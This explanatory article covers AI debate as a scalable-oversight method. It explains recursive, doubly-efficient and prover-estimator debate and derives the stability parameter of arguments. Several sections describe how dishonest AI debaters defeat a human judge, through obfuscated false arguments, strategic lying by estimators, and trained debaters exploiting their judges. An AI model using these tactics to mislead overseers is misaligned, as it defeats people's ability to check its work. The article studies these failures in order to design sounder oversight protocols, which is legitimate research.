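# Stable arguments in AI debate: when a conclusion survives small errors in its subclaims

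## Debate, subclaims and obfuscated arguments

AI debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, which aims to give AI systems accurate training feedback on tasks too long or difficult for a person to evaluate as a whole. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, breaking it into smaller claims until they reach a question simple enough for a human judge to settle. The judge's verdict on that question decides who wins. Since 2025, the main recursive protocols for debaters with limited computing power have required a *stable* argument, roughly one whose conclusion would still hold if the probabilities of many of its subclaims were slightly wrong.

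AI systems need oversight because training reinforces whatever scores well, so a wrong score teaches the wrong behaviour. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. A reader of the finished paper cannot easily tell whether the agent computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and then wrote up the most surprising one. An expert would find out by redoing every step, but then the agent would not have saved any work.

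### How recursive debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the original debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both systems are trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and his co-authors regard as empirical.

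Their example of counting primes shows how a short debate can replace a huge argument. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge never looks at the rest of the range, but if Bob always picks correctly, Alice can win only if her first total was right.

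Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem. With optimal play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, even if the judge has only a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know the true count in each half to tell which half to attack.

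Later work uses a fixed vocabulary for such debates, and a small tree is enough to introduce it. A *prover*, the debater who answers the question and breaks the answer into *subclaims*, defends the claim that a new piece of billing software computes every bill correctly. The claim rests on three subclaims, and each of those rests on three more:

- The software adds up the items correctly: it reads every item, it leaves out cancelled ones, and it uses the current price list.
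- It applies tax correctly: it looks up the customer's country, it has this year's rates, and it exempts the goods that the law exempts.
- It rounds correctly: it rounds only once, it does so after adding tax, and it rounds to the nearest cent.

The *width* q is the number of subclaims under each claim, here three. The *depth* d is the number of levels of splitting, here two, so the tree has q^d = 9 questions at the bottom. The *aggregator* is the rule, agreed at the start, that turns the answers to the subclaims into the answer to the claim. In this tree the rule is "all must be true". If the subclaims were published studies, it might be "a majority must be true". Any aggregator must return the right answer to the claim whenever it receives the right answers to the subclaims.

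The judge sits at the bottom of the tree and answers the simplest questions. Theorists model the judge as a *human-judgment oracle*, a source of correct yes-or-no answers that anyone can query without being able to inspect how it works. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) let the debaters query the oracle too. A debater's query represents a prediction of what a person would say, so only the judge's queries count as human labour. The model assumes that people always answer correctly, though Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras concede that the real oracle is likely to be flawed.

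In a debate over the billing software, the opponent picks one of the three subclaims, then one of the three questions beneath it, and the judge answers that question. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a correct answer can win. This debate has it because, if all nine bottom statements are true, the prover wins whichever one the opponent picks. *Soundness* means that an opponent can beat a prover with a wrong answer. If the software has one fault, at least one bottom statement is false, and an opponent who knows which one will lead the judge to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define both guarantees in terms of probabilities. The judge must accept a true claim with a probability above one half and a false claim with a probability below one half, however much computing power the dishonest side uses. Repeating the debate widens the gap between these probabilities.

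An opponent who can only guess is in a much weaker position. If there is a single false statement at the bottom, a random path finds it with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, so finding it takes nine debates on average, which is manageable. But a tree of width ten and depth six has a million bottom questions, and the guessing opponent would win only about one debate in a million. Soundness in any large debate therefore depends on an opponent who can do better than guess.

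*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the experimental evidence on debate as mixed. Debate between stronger language models helps a weaker judge when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, but otherwise it does not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Training with debate has raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

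### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Real systems have limited computing power and may be unable to find the flaw. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is false, but neither can find the false step. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

One illustration of an obfuscated argument uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. A dishonest prover claims that it has no prime factors, and offers two subclaims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the prover divides the range into q intervals and claims that each contains no factor. The Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that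 the conclusion is false by finding a violation of arithmetic rules that every prime obeys, without finding a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that some interval contains a factor. To identify that interval, the opponent would have to make progress on factoring the number, and the security of RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible.

The odds are easy to work out if the prover splits only the range below the square root, where the smaller of the two primes must lie. (Both published versions split the whole range.) Say the prover makes ten intervals that each seem equally likely to hold the prime. Nine of the ten subclaims are then true. The opponent picks one interval, the prover splits it into ten again, and after roughly 300 levels a single candidate is left. The judge divides by it, almost certainly finds a remainder, and awards the debate to the prover, because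 only one of the about 10^308 whole numbers in the range would give the opponent the win.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, since the honest side might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, and that failing to point to a factor therefore proves little. They worried more about a method that needs no number theory. To defend a false statement F, the prover chooses another statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, and an opponent who does not know whether A is true cannot say which. The prover can then defend each of these two claims in the same way, using a new statement for each. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The prover can repeat this to any depth.

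The worry about obfuscated arguments came from experiments in which Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics puzzles, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the real puzzles were probably too hard for them. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive and by shifting the meaning of their words. The team countered the evasion with a fixed format of claims and objections. They countered the ambiguity with cross-examination, in which a teammate who has seen only the early part of the debate must say what a statement meant. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they had been studying, and it would look like an honest argument.

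The honest arguments were part of the problem. Two that the researchers published had around 30 nodes each, with less than half of the tree filled in. The debaters' widest disagreement at any bottom node was about 100% confidence against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater there, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

This evidence is only suggestive. The write-up contains worked examples but no win rates, and when a reader asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". The write-up shows that people can produce such arguments outside cryptography, but not how often trained systems would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues read it more strongly, as a sign that debaters in some settings are likely to drift towards obfuscation.

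Letting the opponent win by saying "there is a flaw somewhere, though I cannot say where" would not repair the game, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other doubts, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be fine. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if it is either small enough that someone could find a single flaw or "robust enough" to be correct unless it contains many flaws.

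### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, is limited to arguments that are small in this sense, though they can still be very long. The prover writes out the entire argument, down to steps that a person could judge. The opponent reads all of it and picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. If humans always answer the same question the same way, the judge answers a constant number of questions however long the argument is, and the honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the argument once.

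Obfuscation fails because no subclaim contains unwritten steps. An opponent who can judge each step can check them all and will recognise a false one. A prover who claims that RSA-2048 is prime would have to write a line for every candidate factor, and could not finish.

The drawback is the length of the list. As Li and colleagues point out, applying this protocol to a tree of subclaims cuts the judge's questions to one but still takes time proportional to q^d, so the debaters have to produce and read all million bottom steps of a tree with width ten and depth six. For a software change, the prover would need to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate was attractive because it seemed to avoid this work. Some knowledge may also be impossible to write down at a feasible length. A physicist may trust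 an approach after years of working on similar problems, and an argument that a layperson could check line by line might be far longer than the physicist's own reasoning.

The 2023 protocol also includes an early condition similar to stability. Human answers vary, so each answer has a probability. For example, three in four raters might say that a study has a clear methodological flaw. In an argument of T steps, shifts of about 1/T in the probability of each answer can add up to a large shift in the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit K such that shifting each answer's probability by at most ε shifts the probability of the final result by less than K·ε. The number of questions for the judge grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only when K is small compared with the square root of T.

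### Stating doubt without finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate returns to recursion and gives the second debater an easier job. This debater, the *estimator*, assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the prover gains only by showing where those probabilities are wrong and in which direction. Irving and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater making it had overstated their confidence. The debaters in the 2020 experiments also gave probabilities. Prover-estimator debate adds the requirement that the prover find the errors in the estimator's probabilities.

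In the primality example with ten intervals, the estimator gives each interval a 10% chance of holding the factor. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it most likely picks an empty interval, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the prover's reward proportional to the error, so the obfuscating prover earns very little even though the estimator has not found the factor.

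An honest prover can face the same problem. Suppose a true claim rests on ten true subclaims, all of which must hold, and a dishonest estimator insists that exactly one of them is false, with a 10% chance for each. These estimates imply that the claim is certainly false, though none is off by more than ten points. The honest prover knows that all ten subclaims are true but, like the obfuscating prover, can point only to a small error in each estimate. To win clearly, the honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion would survive ten-point doubts about the individual subclaims.

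## What it means for an argument to be stable

The dishonest estimator's ten small doubts added up to certainty because the possible errors never overlapped. In a stable argument, no combination of small errors can change the conclusion that much. Whether an argument is stable depends on its aggregator and on the true answers to its subclaims.

### The definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the definition in the July 2026 version of their paper on prover-estimator debate, which corrects an earlier version that relied on conditional probabilities. Take one claim with q subclaims. Write z = (z₁, …, z_q) for the true answers and M for the aggregator, so that M(z) is the correct answer to the claim. Now replace the true answers with answers z′ drawn at random, from any probability distribution in which each single answer has at most a small chance ε of being wrong:

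P[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for every subclaim i.

The argument is *ρ-stable* at this claim if, for every ε above zero and every such distribution,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ·ε.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρ times ε. With a ρ of 3, error rates of 1% in the subclaims can become at most 3% in the conclusion. An argument that is 3-stable is also 4-stable, so its *stability parameter* is the smallest ρ for which it is ρ-stable, and a lower value means a more stable argument.

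The first condition limits only *marginal probabilities*, meaning the probability that each answer is wrong, considered on its own. The errors may be independent, always occur together, or exclude each other, as they did in the estimator's story. The bound has to hold for the worst of these patterns. In that story, ε is 10% and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is at least 10.

A debate tree contains many such claims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues require ρ-stability at every one that the debate might reach. The ρ factors multiply from level to level. In the billing software tree, if all nine bottom statements are true, each group of three has a ρ of 3. Error rates of 1% at the bottom can then become 3% in the middle and 9% at the top.

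### Finding the worst pattern of errors

To work out ρ in a small example, suppose a museum accepts a painting as genuine if the canvas dates from the right period and at least two of three expert attributions are sound. Suppose also that all four subclaims are true.

A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims for which reversing all the answers at once reverses the conclusion. The canvas is a sensitive block by itself, and so is any pair of experts. Larger sets that contain one of these are sensitive too, but they require more errors to reverse the conclusion, so only the canvas and the three pairs matter.

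Any pattern of errors gives each set of subclaims some probability of being the set that is wrong. The conclusion is wrong exactly when that set is a sensitive block. With ε at 10%, the worst pattern is this:

- The canvas alone is wrong with probability 10%.
- Each of the three pairs of experts is wrong with probability 5%.
- Nothing is wrong with probability 75%.

Each expert belongs to two pairs and is therefore wrong 10% of the time, which is just within the limit. The conclusion is wrong 25% of the time, so ρ is at least 2.5.

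Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that this search is a known problem. Divide the probability of each sensitive block B by ε and call the result its weight w_B. The task is then a linear program, that is, the maximisation of a sum under linear constraints:

maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 and, for every subclaim i, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i.

The highest possible total is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the aggregator at the true answers. The quantity comes from query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm must read to compute an answer. Kulkarni and Tal (2013) report in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that two groups had recently introduced it independently.

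It equals ρ because ε times the optimum is the highest error rate the conclusion can have, for every ε up to 1/ρ. Any pattern of errors, divided by ε, satisfies the constraints, so the rate cannot exceed this bound. Multiplying the optimal weights by ε gives a pattern of errors that reaches it, with the remaining probability going to "no errors". This requires the multiplied weights to add up to no more than 1, which they do when ε is at most 1/ρ. For larger ε, the bound ρ·ε exceeds 100% and holds trivially.

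### Proving that no pattern is worse

One bad pattern shows that ρ is at least 2.5 for the museum, but a worse pattern might exist. To rule it out, one can use the dual of the linear program, a second program with the same optimum. It puts the weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimise Σ tᵢ over all subclaims i, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B.

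In the museum example, we give the canvas a weight of 1 and each expert a weight of ½. Each pair of experts then also weighs 1, and the total weight is 2.5, so ρ is exactly 2.5.

These weights work as a proof because, whenever the conclusion is wrong, the wrong subclaims form a sensitive block and together weigh at least 1. The probability of a wrong conclusion is therefore at most the average total weight of the wrong subclaims, which equals the sum of each subclaim's weight times its error rate. The error rates can differ. If the canvas dating is wrong 2% of the time and each expert 20% of the time, the museum's conclusion is wrong at most 1 × 2% + 3 × ½ × 20% = 32% of the time. The weights measure how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim. Li and colleagues later built a debate protocol that uses them to choose which subclaim to examine.

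The two programs also give lower and upper bounds on ρ. If the conclusion can be reversed, at least one sensitive block exists. Giving that block a weight of 1 and every other block 0 satisfies the constraints, so ρ is at least 1. This means that if all the subclaims in the block are wrong together with probability ε, the conclusion is also wrong with probability ε. More evidence cannot bring ρ below 1, because the definition allows all the errors to occur together. Giving every subclaim a weight of 1 always satisfies the dual, so ρ is at most q.

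A tighter upper limit is often easy to find. If at least b answers must be wrong to reverse the conclusion, then a weight of 1/b on each subclaim satisfies the dual, so ρ is at most q/b. Li and colleagues use this bound to compare their condition with one from another 2026 protocol, which requires the result to hold even if any small fraction of the answers is corrupted.

### Values for common rules

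Under "all must hold", when all q subclaims are true, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. These blocks do not overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, and ρ is q, the highest value possible. If one or more subclaims are false, the conclusion is false, and the only way to reverse it is to reverse exactly the false answers. Those answers form the only sensitive block, so ρ is 1.

For "at least one holds", the cases are reversed. When at least one subclaim is true, errors reverse the conclusion only by making every true subclaim false and leaving the rest unchanged, so there is again a single block and ρ is 1. When no subclaim is true, any single error reverses the conclusion, and ρ is q.

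Parity is the rule that the claim is true if an odd number of subclaims are true. A lamp controlled by several switches works this way, because flipping any one of them turns the lamp on or off. Any single error reverses the conclusion, whatever the true answers are, so ρ is always q.

Rules of the form "at least k of q must hold" cover most arguments from a body of evidence. Suppose m subclaims are true, enough to make the claim true. To reverse it, at least m − k + 1 of the true subclaims must come out false, and a false subclaim that comes out true only makes this harder. Putting a weight of 1/(m − k + 1) on each true subclaim satisfies the dual, and the total is m/(m − k + 1). A matching pattern of errors picks m − k + 1 of the true subclaims at random and gets exactly those wrong. Each true subclaim is then wrong with probability (m − k + 1)/m while the conclusion is always wrong. So

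ρ = m/(m − k + 1).

When too few subclaims are true, the same reasoning applied to the false ones gives (q − m)/(k − m).

| Rule | True answers | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All q must hold | all true | q |
| All q must hold | one or more false | 1 |
| At least one of q holds | one or more true | 1 |
| At least one of q holds | none true | q |
| Parity of q | any | q |
| At least k of q | m true, m ≥ k | m/(m − k + 1) |
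| At least k of q | m true, m < k | (q − m)/(k − m) |
| Majority of 99 | 99 true | 1.98 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 true | 3.88 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 true | 50 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both give ρ = 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of a large number of subclaims are true. With 66 of 99 true, 17 of the true subclaims must fail to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.88. Adding more subclaims barely changes ρ as long as two thirds of them are true. With 6,666 of 9,999 true, ρ is still just under 4, whereas an argument in which all 9,999 subclaims must be true has a ρ of 9,999.

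A lower threshold makes positive conclusions more stable and negative ones less stable. When 99 subclaims are all true, ρ is 99 if all must hold, 1.98 if a majority must hold, and 1 if at least one must hold. When all 99 are false, the values for "all" and "at least one" swap, and a majority still gives 1.98. The prover can't choose a threshold for stability alone, because the rule must still give the right answer to the claim.

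Adding backup evidence may not make an argument more stable. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule called Tribes, which requires at least one true subclaim in every group. For example, a safety case might have five requirements, each supported by several tests, with one sound test enough to establish a requirement. If every requirement has at least one sound test, ρ is 5 however many tests each requirement has, because the definition has to allow for all the tests for one requirement being wrong at the same time.

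### Sensitivity, block sensitivity and certificates

Query complexity has three older measures that are easy to confuse with ρ. All of them describe an aggregator at a given set of answers:

- *Sensitivity* is the number of single subclaims whose reversal alone reverses the conclusion.
- *Block sensitivity* is the largest number of sensitive blocks that do not overlap.
- *Certificate complexity* is the smallest number of subclaims whose answers settle the conclusion, whatever the other answers are.

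Kulkarni and Tal note that, for any given set of answers, ρ is at least the block sensitivity and at most the certificate complexity. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs, 2018) adds that sensitivity is at most the block sensitivity. In the museum example, sensitivity is 1 (only the canvas), block sensitivity is 2 (the canvas and one pair of experts), ρ is 2.5, and certificate complexity is 3 (the canvas and two experts).

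The gaps are wider for a majority of 99 with 66 true. Sensitivity is 0 because no single error can reverse the result, so someone who looked only at single errors would conclude that the argument is perfectly safe. Each sensitive block needs 17 of the 66 true subclaims. Three separate blocks use 51, and the remaining 15 are too few for a fourth, so block sensitivity is 3. ρ is 3.88. Certificate complexity is 50 because being certain of the majority requires confirming 50 true subclaims.

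Restricting every weight in the first linear program to 0 or 1, so that each block is either used or not, gives block sensitivity. The same restriction on the dual gives certificate complexity. ρ lies between them because it allows fractional weights. Errors can also behave fractionally, since a subclaim can belong to one block on some occasions and to another on others.

Block sensitivity can greatly understate the risk when blocks overlap. A simplified version of an example from Ambainis and colleagues concerns six people at a party, no two of whom have met. The claim is that one of them has met all the others, and each of the 15 subclaims says that a particular pair has met. Errors reverse the conclusion only if they include all five pairs involving one person. Any two people form a pair that belongs to both of their blocks, so no two sensitive blocks are disjoint, and block sensitivity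 is 1. But suppose we pick one of the six at random and make all five of that person's pairs wrong. The conclusion is then always wrong, though each pair is wrong only a third of the time. ρ is therefore at least 3, and giving each of the 15 pairs a weight of 1/5 shows that it is exactly 3. As the number of people increases, ρ grows without limit while block sensitivity stays at 1.

Certificate complexity errs in the other direction, because it counts the look-ups needed for certainty. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* defines a version for a checker who accepts some risk of error. The checker knows what the answers are supposed to be and looks up some of the real ones, chosen at random. The checker must always accept if the real answers match the supposed ones, and must reject at least half the time if the real answers would reverse the conclusion. The smallest average number of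 look-ups that achieves this is the *randomised certificate complexity*. Kulkarni and Tal report that it equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor.

Checking subclaims at random can greatly reduce the number of checks, as in the example where 66 of 99 subclaims are supposedly true. If most of the 99 are false, at least 17 of those 66 must be false, and checking three of the 66 at random finds a false one about 60% of the time. Being certain of finding one would take 50 checks. Aaronson's example is a rule that requires the number of true subclaims to be at least the square root of the total, so at least ten of a hundred must be true. If none is true, certificate complexity is 91, because even 90 confirmed falsehoods leave ten subclaims that might all be true. In the same case, ρ is only 100/10 = 10.

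### A stable question and a stable argument

Work on query complexity usually reports each measure for the worst possible input. By that standard, "all must hold" and "at least one holds" both score 99 for 99 subclaims, and "more than half hold" scores 50. These figures are of little use for judging a particular debate, where ρ depends on which answers are true. If a piece of software has nine parts that must all work, the claim that it has no fault can have a ρ of 9. If the software does have a fault, the same nine subclaims support the opposite conclusion with a ρ of 1. People who disagree about how many studies in a field are sound will therefore also disagree about how stable an argument from those studies is.

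The same true conclusion can have both stable and unstable arguments. In the billing software example, a prover could list the nine statements about the software's parts and require all of them to hold, for a ρ of 9. A prover could also run 30 tests on complete bills. Each test would have a subclaim that the test is sound and the software passed it, and the argument would require at least 20 of the 30 subclaims to be true. If all 30 are true, ρ is 30/11, or about 2.7. This rule is valid only if any fault in the software would make at least 11 of the subclaims false. The tests therefore have to overlap a great deal, and a fault that affected only one rare kind of bill could go undetected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe code review similarly, with the prover having to supply enough tests to make a convincing case together, even if the estimator doubts each one.

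A stable argument is different from a stable question, in the sense of one whose answer would not change if the facts changed slightly. A mathematical theorem is true whatever happens, yet a proof in which all of a hundred steps must hold has a ρ of 100. Conversely, a question can be close and still have a stable argument. A motion that passes by 50 votes to 49 is about as close as a question can be, and an argument that goes ballot by ballot has a ρ of 50. But if everyone agrees to accept the majority result of five recounts, and all five found that the motion passed, an argument with one subclaim for each recount has a ρ of only 5/3. The prover may still have to defend each recount, and if that defence goes ballot by ballot, it again has a ρ of 50. The new argument therefore helps only if the judge can settle the subclaims about the recounts directly, or if the prover has a stable argument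 for each.

The prover needs only one stable argument, so unstable ways of splitting the claim do no harm unless the prover uses them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to push provers towards stable arguments, because a prover that uses an unstable one loses on average. But for some true claims, every split that the prover can produce efficiently may be unstable, even if the prover can answer the subclaims correctly. Prover-estimator debate then rejects a correct argument, because it cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments.

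## Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Prover-estimator debate rewards the debaters according to the estimator's probabilities and never checks whether an argument is stable. Under these rules, a dishonest prover gets almost no reward against a good enough estimator, whatever argument it uses. An honest prover can count on a reward only if its argument is stable, because only then do the rewards from one round make up for losses in the round before.

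### The protocol round by round

Both debaters know the question, the aggregator and the value of ρ, which the designers fix in advance. The *reward ratio* is r = 1/ρ. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. A debate over a tree of depth d has an opening, followed by rounds numbered from d down to 0.

In the opening, the prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol then draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and gives the prover a reward of r^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.

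Each round k from d down to 1 has five steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution, meaning a probability for each of the 2^q possible patterns of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one pattern from this distribution and applies the aggregator. The result is 1 if the pattern makes the claim true and 0 if it does not. If the estimator had given the claim a probability of p, a prover who said "too low" receives r^k × (result − p). A prover who said "too high" receives the opposite amount, and one who said "about right" receives nothing.
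5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Its marginal probability in the joint distribution is the next estimate in dispute.

In round 0, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw, and the payment has a weight of 1. The prover must supply the evidence the judge needs without seeing the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor that evidence to the path the debate took.

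Step 4 rewards the prover for catching the estimator in an inconsistency. Suppose the estimator gives a claim 30%, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 80%. A prover who said "too low" gains half of r^k on average. The estimator can prevent this gain by sticking to its first figure, but then its probabilities for the subclaims have to support a false figure, and in round 0 the judge compares one probability with the truth. The weights grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so the estimator loses more if it is caught late.

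### Why a dishonest prover earns almost nothing

To keep a dishonest prover's payments small, the estimator needs probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. In the primality example, the prover might see two lists of the ten intervals. One marks the interval that contains the factor, and the other marks an interval drawn at random using the estimator's probability of 10% for each. If the prover cannot tell which list is real, it also cannot tell which of the estimator's probabilities are too low.

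Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the exact condition from the theory of prediction, where it is called *outcome indistinguishability*. Write h(x) for the distribution that the estimator gives on question x. A test f is any calculation that looks at the question, a pattern of answers and the estimator's distribution, and returns a score between −1 and 1. The estimator is indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if every test in a given class satisfies

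| average of f(x, true answers, h(x)) − average of f(x, answers drawn from h(x), h(x)) | < δ,

with the averages taken over the distribution of questions. The class contains the tests that a small circuit can compute by calling on the prover a few times. The prover's own payments are tests of this kind.

The proof shows that such an estimator exists by building one with online gradient descent, which corrects a forecast step by step. It starts by giving all 2^q patterns the same probability. If some test can tell the estimator's draws from the truth by δ or more, the method shifts probability in the direction the test indicates and then restores a valid distribution. A standard bound shows that after on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections, no test in the class can tell them apart by that much. The finished estimator only has to repeat these corrections on each new question, calling on the prover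 as it does so.

With this estimator, the prover's average payment in each round is close to zero. In round k, the protocol draws a pattern from the estimator's distribution. Replacing the draw with the true answers would change the prover's average payment by less than δ. Given the true answers, the aggregator returns the right answer to the current claim. The remaining payment depends on whether the prover can tell in which direction the estimate for that claim was wrong. The indistinguishability of the previous round's estimates keeps this remainder below δ too. The only substantial payment is the opening one, which averages r^(d+1) times the share of questions that the prover answers correctly.

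Soundness doesn't require stability. The argument for soundness assumes that the aggregator gives the right answer when it receives the right answers, but it doesn't depend on how much wrong answers change the aggregator's output.

The protocol needs an estimator that can draw on the prover's abilities. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented it in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the Alignment Forum, where a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

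The proof also shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but it does not establish whether ordinary training would find it. Every correction in the construction uses the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody can compute in a hard case, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their algorithm cannot be run.

### One debate in numbers

In one example, a claim is true if a majority of 99 studies are sound, and the judge settles each study directly, so d = 1. The designers have set ρ to 4, so r is 1/4. The opening is worth up to 1/16, round 1 has weight 1/4, and round 0 has weight 1. The prover is honest. It answers yes, says "too low" about true claims, and picks the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest from the truth.

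An honest estimator opens with 100%. The prover receives 1/16, or 0.0625, and nothing afterwards, since all later estimates are correct.

Suppose that 66 studies are sound and the estimator opens by giving the claim a probability of 0%. The prover receives nothing in the opening. In round 1, the estimator can back down and give correct probabilities for the studies. These imply that the claim is true, so the prover receives 1/4 × (1 − 0) = 0.25. If the estimator instead keeps denying the claim, every pattern in its distribution must have a majority of unsound studies. It loses least by using the worst-case pattern behind ρ, which treats a random 17 of the 66 sound studies as unsound. Each of the 66 then has a 17/66, or about 26%, chance of being unsound. The prover receives nothing in round 1 because the estimator's probabilities are consistent with its denial. In round 0, the prover picks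 any sound study, the judge confirms it, and the prover receives 1 − 49/66, or about 0.26. Either way, the estimator loses about four times as much by lying as it would by telling the truth.

With only 50 sound studies, the estimator needs to call only one of them unsound. It picks that one at random, so each study still gets a 98% probability of being sound. The judge again confirms whichever study the prover picks, but the prover now receives only 0.02.

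| What the estimator does | Prover's payoff, 66 of 99 sound | Prover's payoff, 50 of 99 sound |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Denies the claim, then backs down | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Denies the claim and spreads the error | 0.26 | 0.02 |

In the close case, the estimator receives a smaller penalty for lying than for telling the truth, even though the claim is true, the prover makes no mistakes, and the judge is always right.

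### Where stability enters the proof

The general proof adds up how much an estimator can gain over an honest one by lying. Let ε(d+1) be the error in the lying estimator's opening estimate, and let ε(k) be its largest error on any subclaim in round k.

- In the opening, the lie saves the estimator r^(d+1)·ε(d+1).
- In round k, the estimator loses r^k·ε(k+1) because its earlier estimate was wrong, but the wrong probabilities it now gives for the subclaims win some of this back. Stability limits that part to r^k·ρ·ε(k), so the estimator's gain is at most r^k·(ρ·ε(k) − ε(k+1)).
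- In round 0, the judge exposes the remaining error, and the estimator loses ε(1).

Since r = 1/ρ, the amount that the estimator can win back in round k is r^(k−1)·ε(k), which is exactly what it loses for the same error in the next round. (The published sum has a misprint in its last-round term, which has to be negative for this cancellation to work.) All the errors in between drop out, and the total is

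−(r^d − r^(d+1))·ε(d+1).

This is negative for any error in the opening estimate, as long as ρ is above 1. The estimator also gains nothing by lying lower in the tree, so it does best by telling the truth, and the prover receives at least r^(d+1).

The proof uses stability only to limit what the estimator can win back. If the argument's real stability parameter is ρ′, larger than the ρ that sets the payments, round k can leave the estimator with a surplus of r^k·(ρ′ − ρ)·ε(k). In the debate with 50 sound studies, this surplus is 1/4 × (50 − 4) × 0.02 = 0.23. Without it, lying would leave the estimator 1/4 − 1/16 = 0.1875 worse off than telling the truth. With it, lying leaves the estimator 0.0425 better off, which is the difference between 0.0625 and 0.02.

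The designers could protect the prover in this case by setting ρ to 50. The later rounds would then count for much more relative to the opening, and the estimator would again prefer the truth. But the honest prover's guaranteed reward would fall from 1/16 to 1/2,500. In a tree of depth six, the guaranteed reward is 1/16,384 with a ρ of 4, and about one in 780 billion with a ρ of 50. A learner would have trouble detecting such a small reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to receive a useful signal, compared with q^d for plain recursive debate with an opponent that guesses.

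### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 6.1 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues combines the two halves. For completeness, some prover must be able to answer correctly every subclaim that can come up, and its argument must be ρ-stable. If each condition holds for all but a share γ of the questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions an honest prover expects at least 1/ρ^(d+1), against an estimator with any amount of computing power. For soundness, every prover has some estimator that holds its average payoff to

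(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a margin of error the designers can choose. The estimator's size grows in proportion to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question.

The factor 2^(3q) comes from having to represent a probability for every pattern of answers. It is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and around 10^89 for 99. The 99 studies illustrate completeness well, but the soundness bound has no practical use for 99 subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. Arguments with few subclaims can still be stable. A majority of nine, all true, has a ρ of just 1.8, but the factor is still 2^27, or about 134 million.

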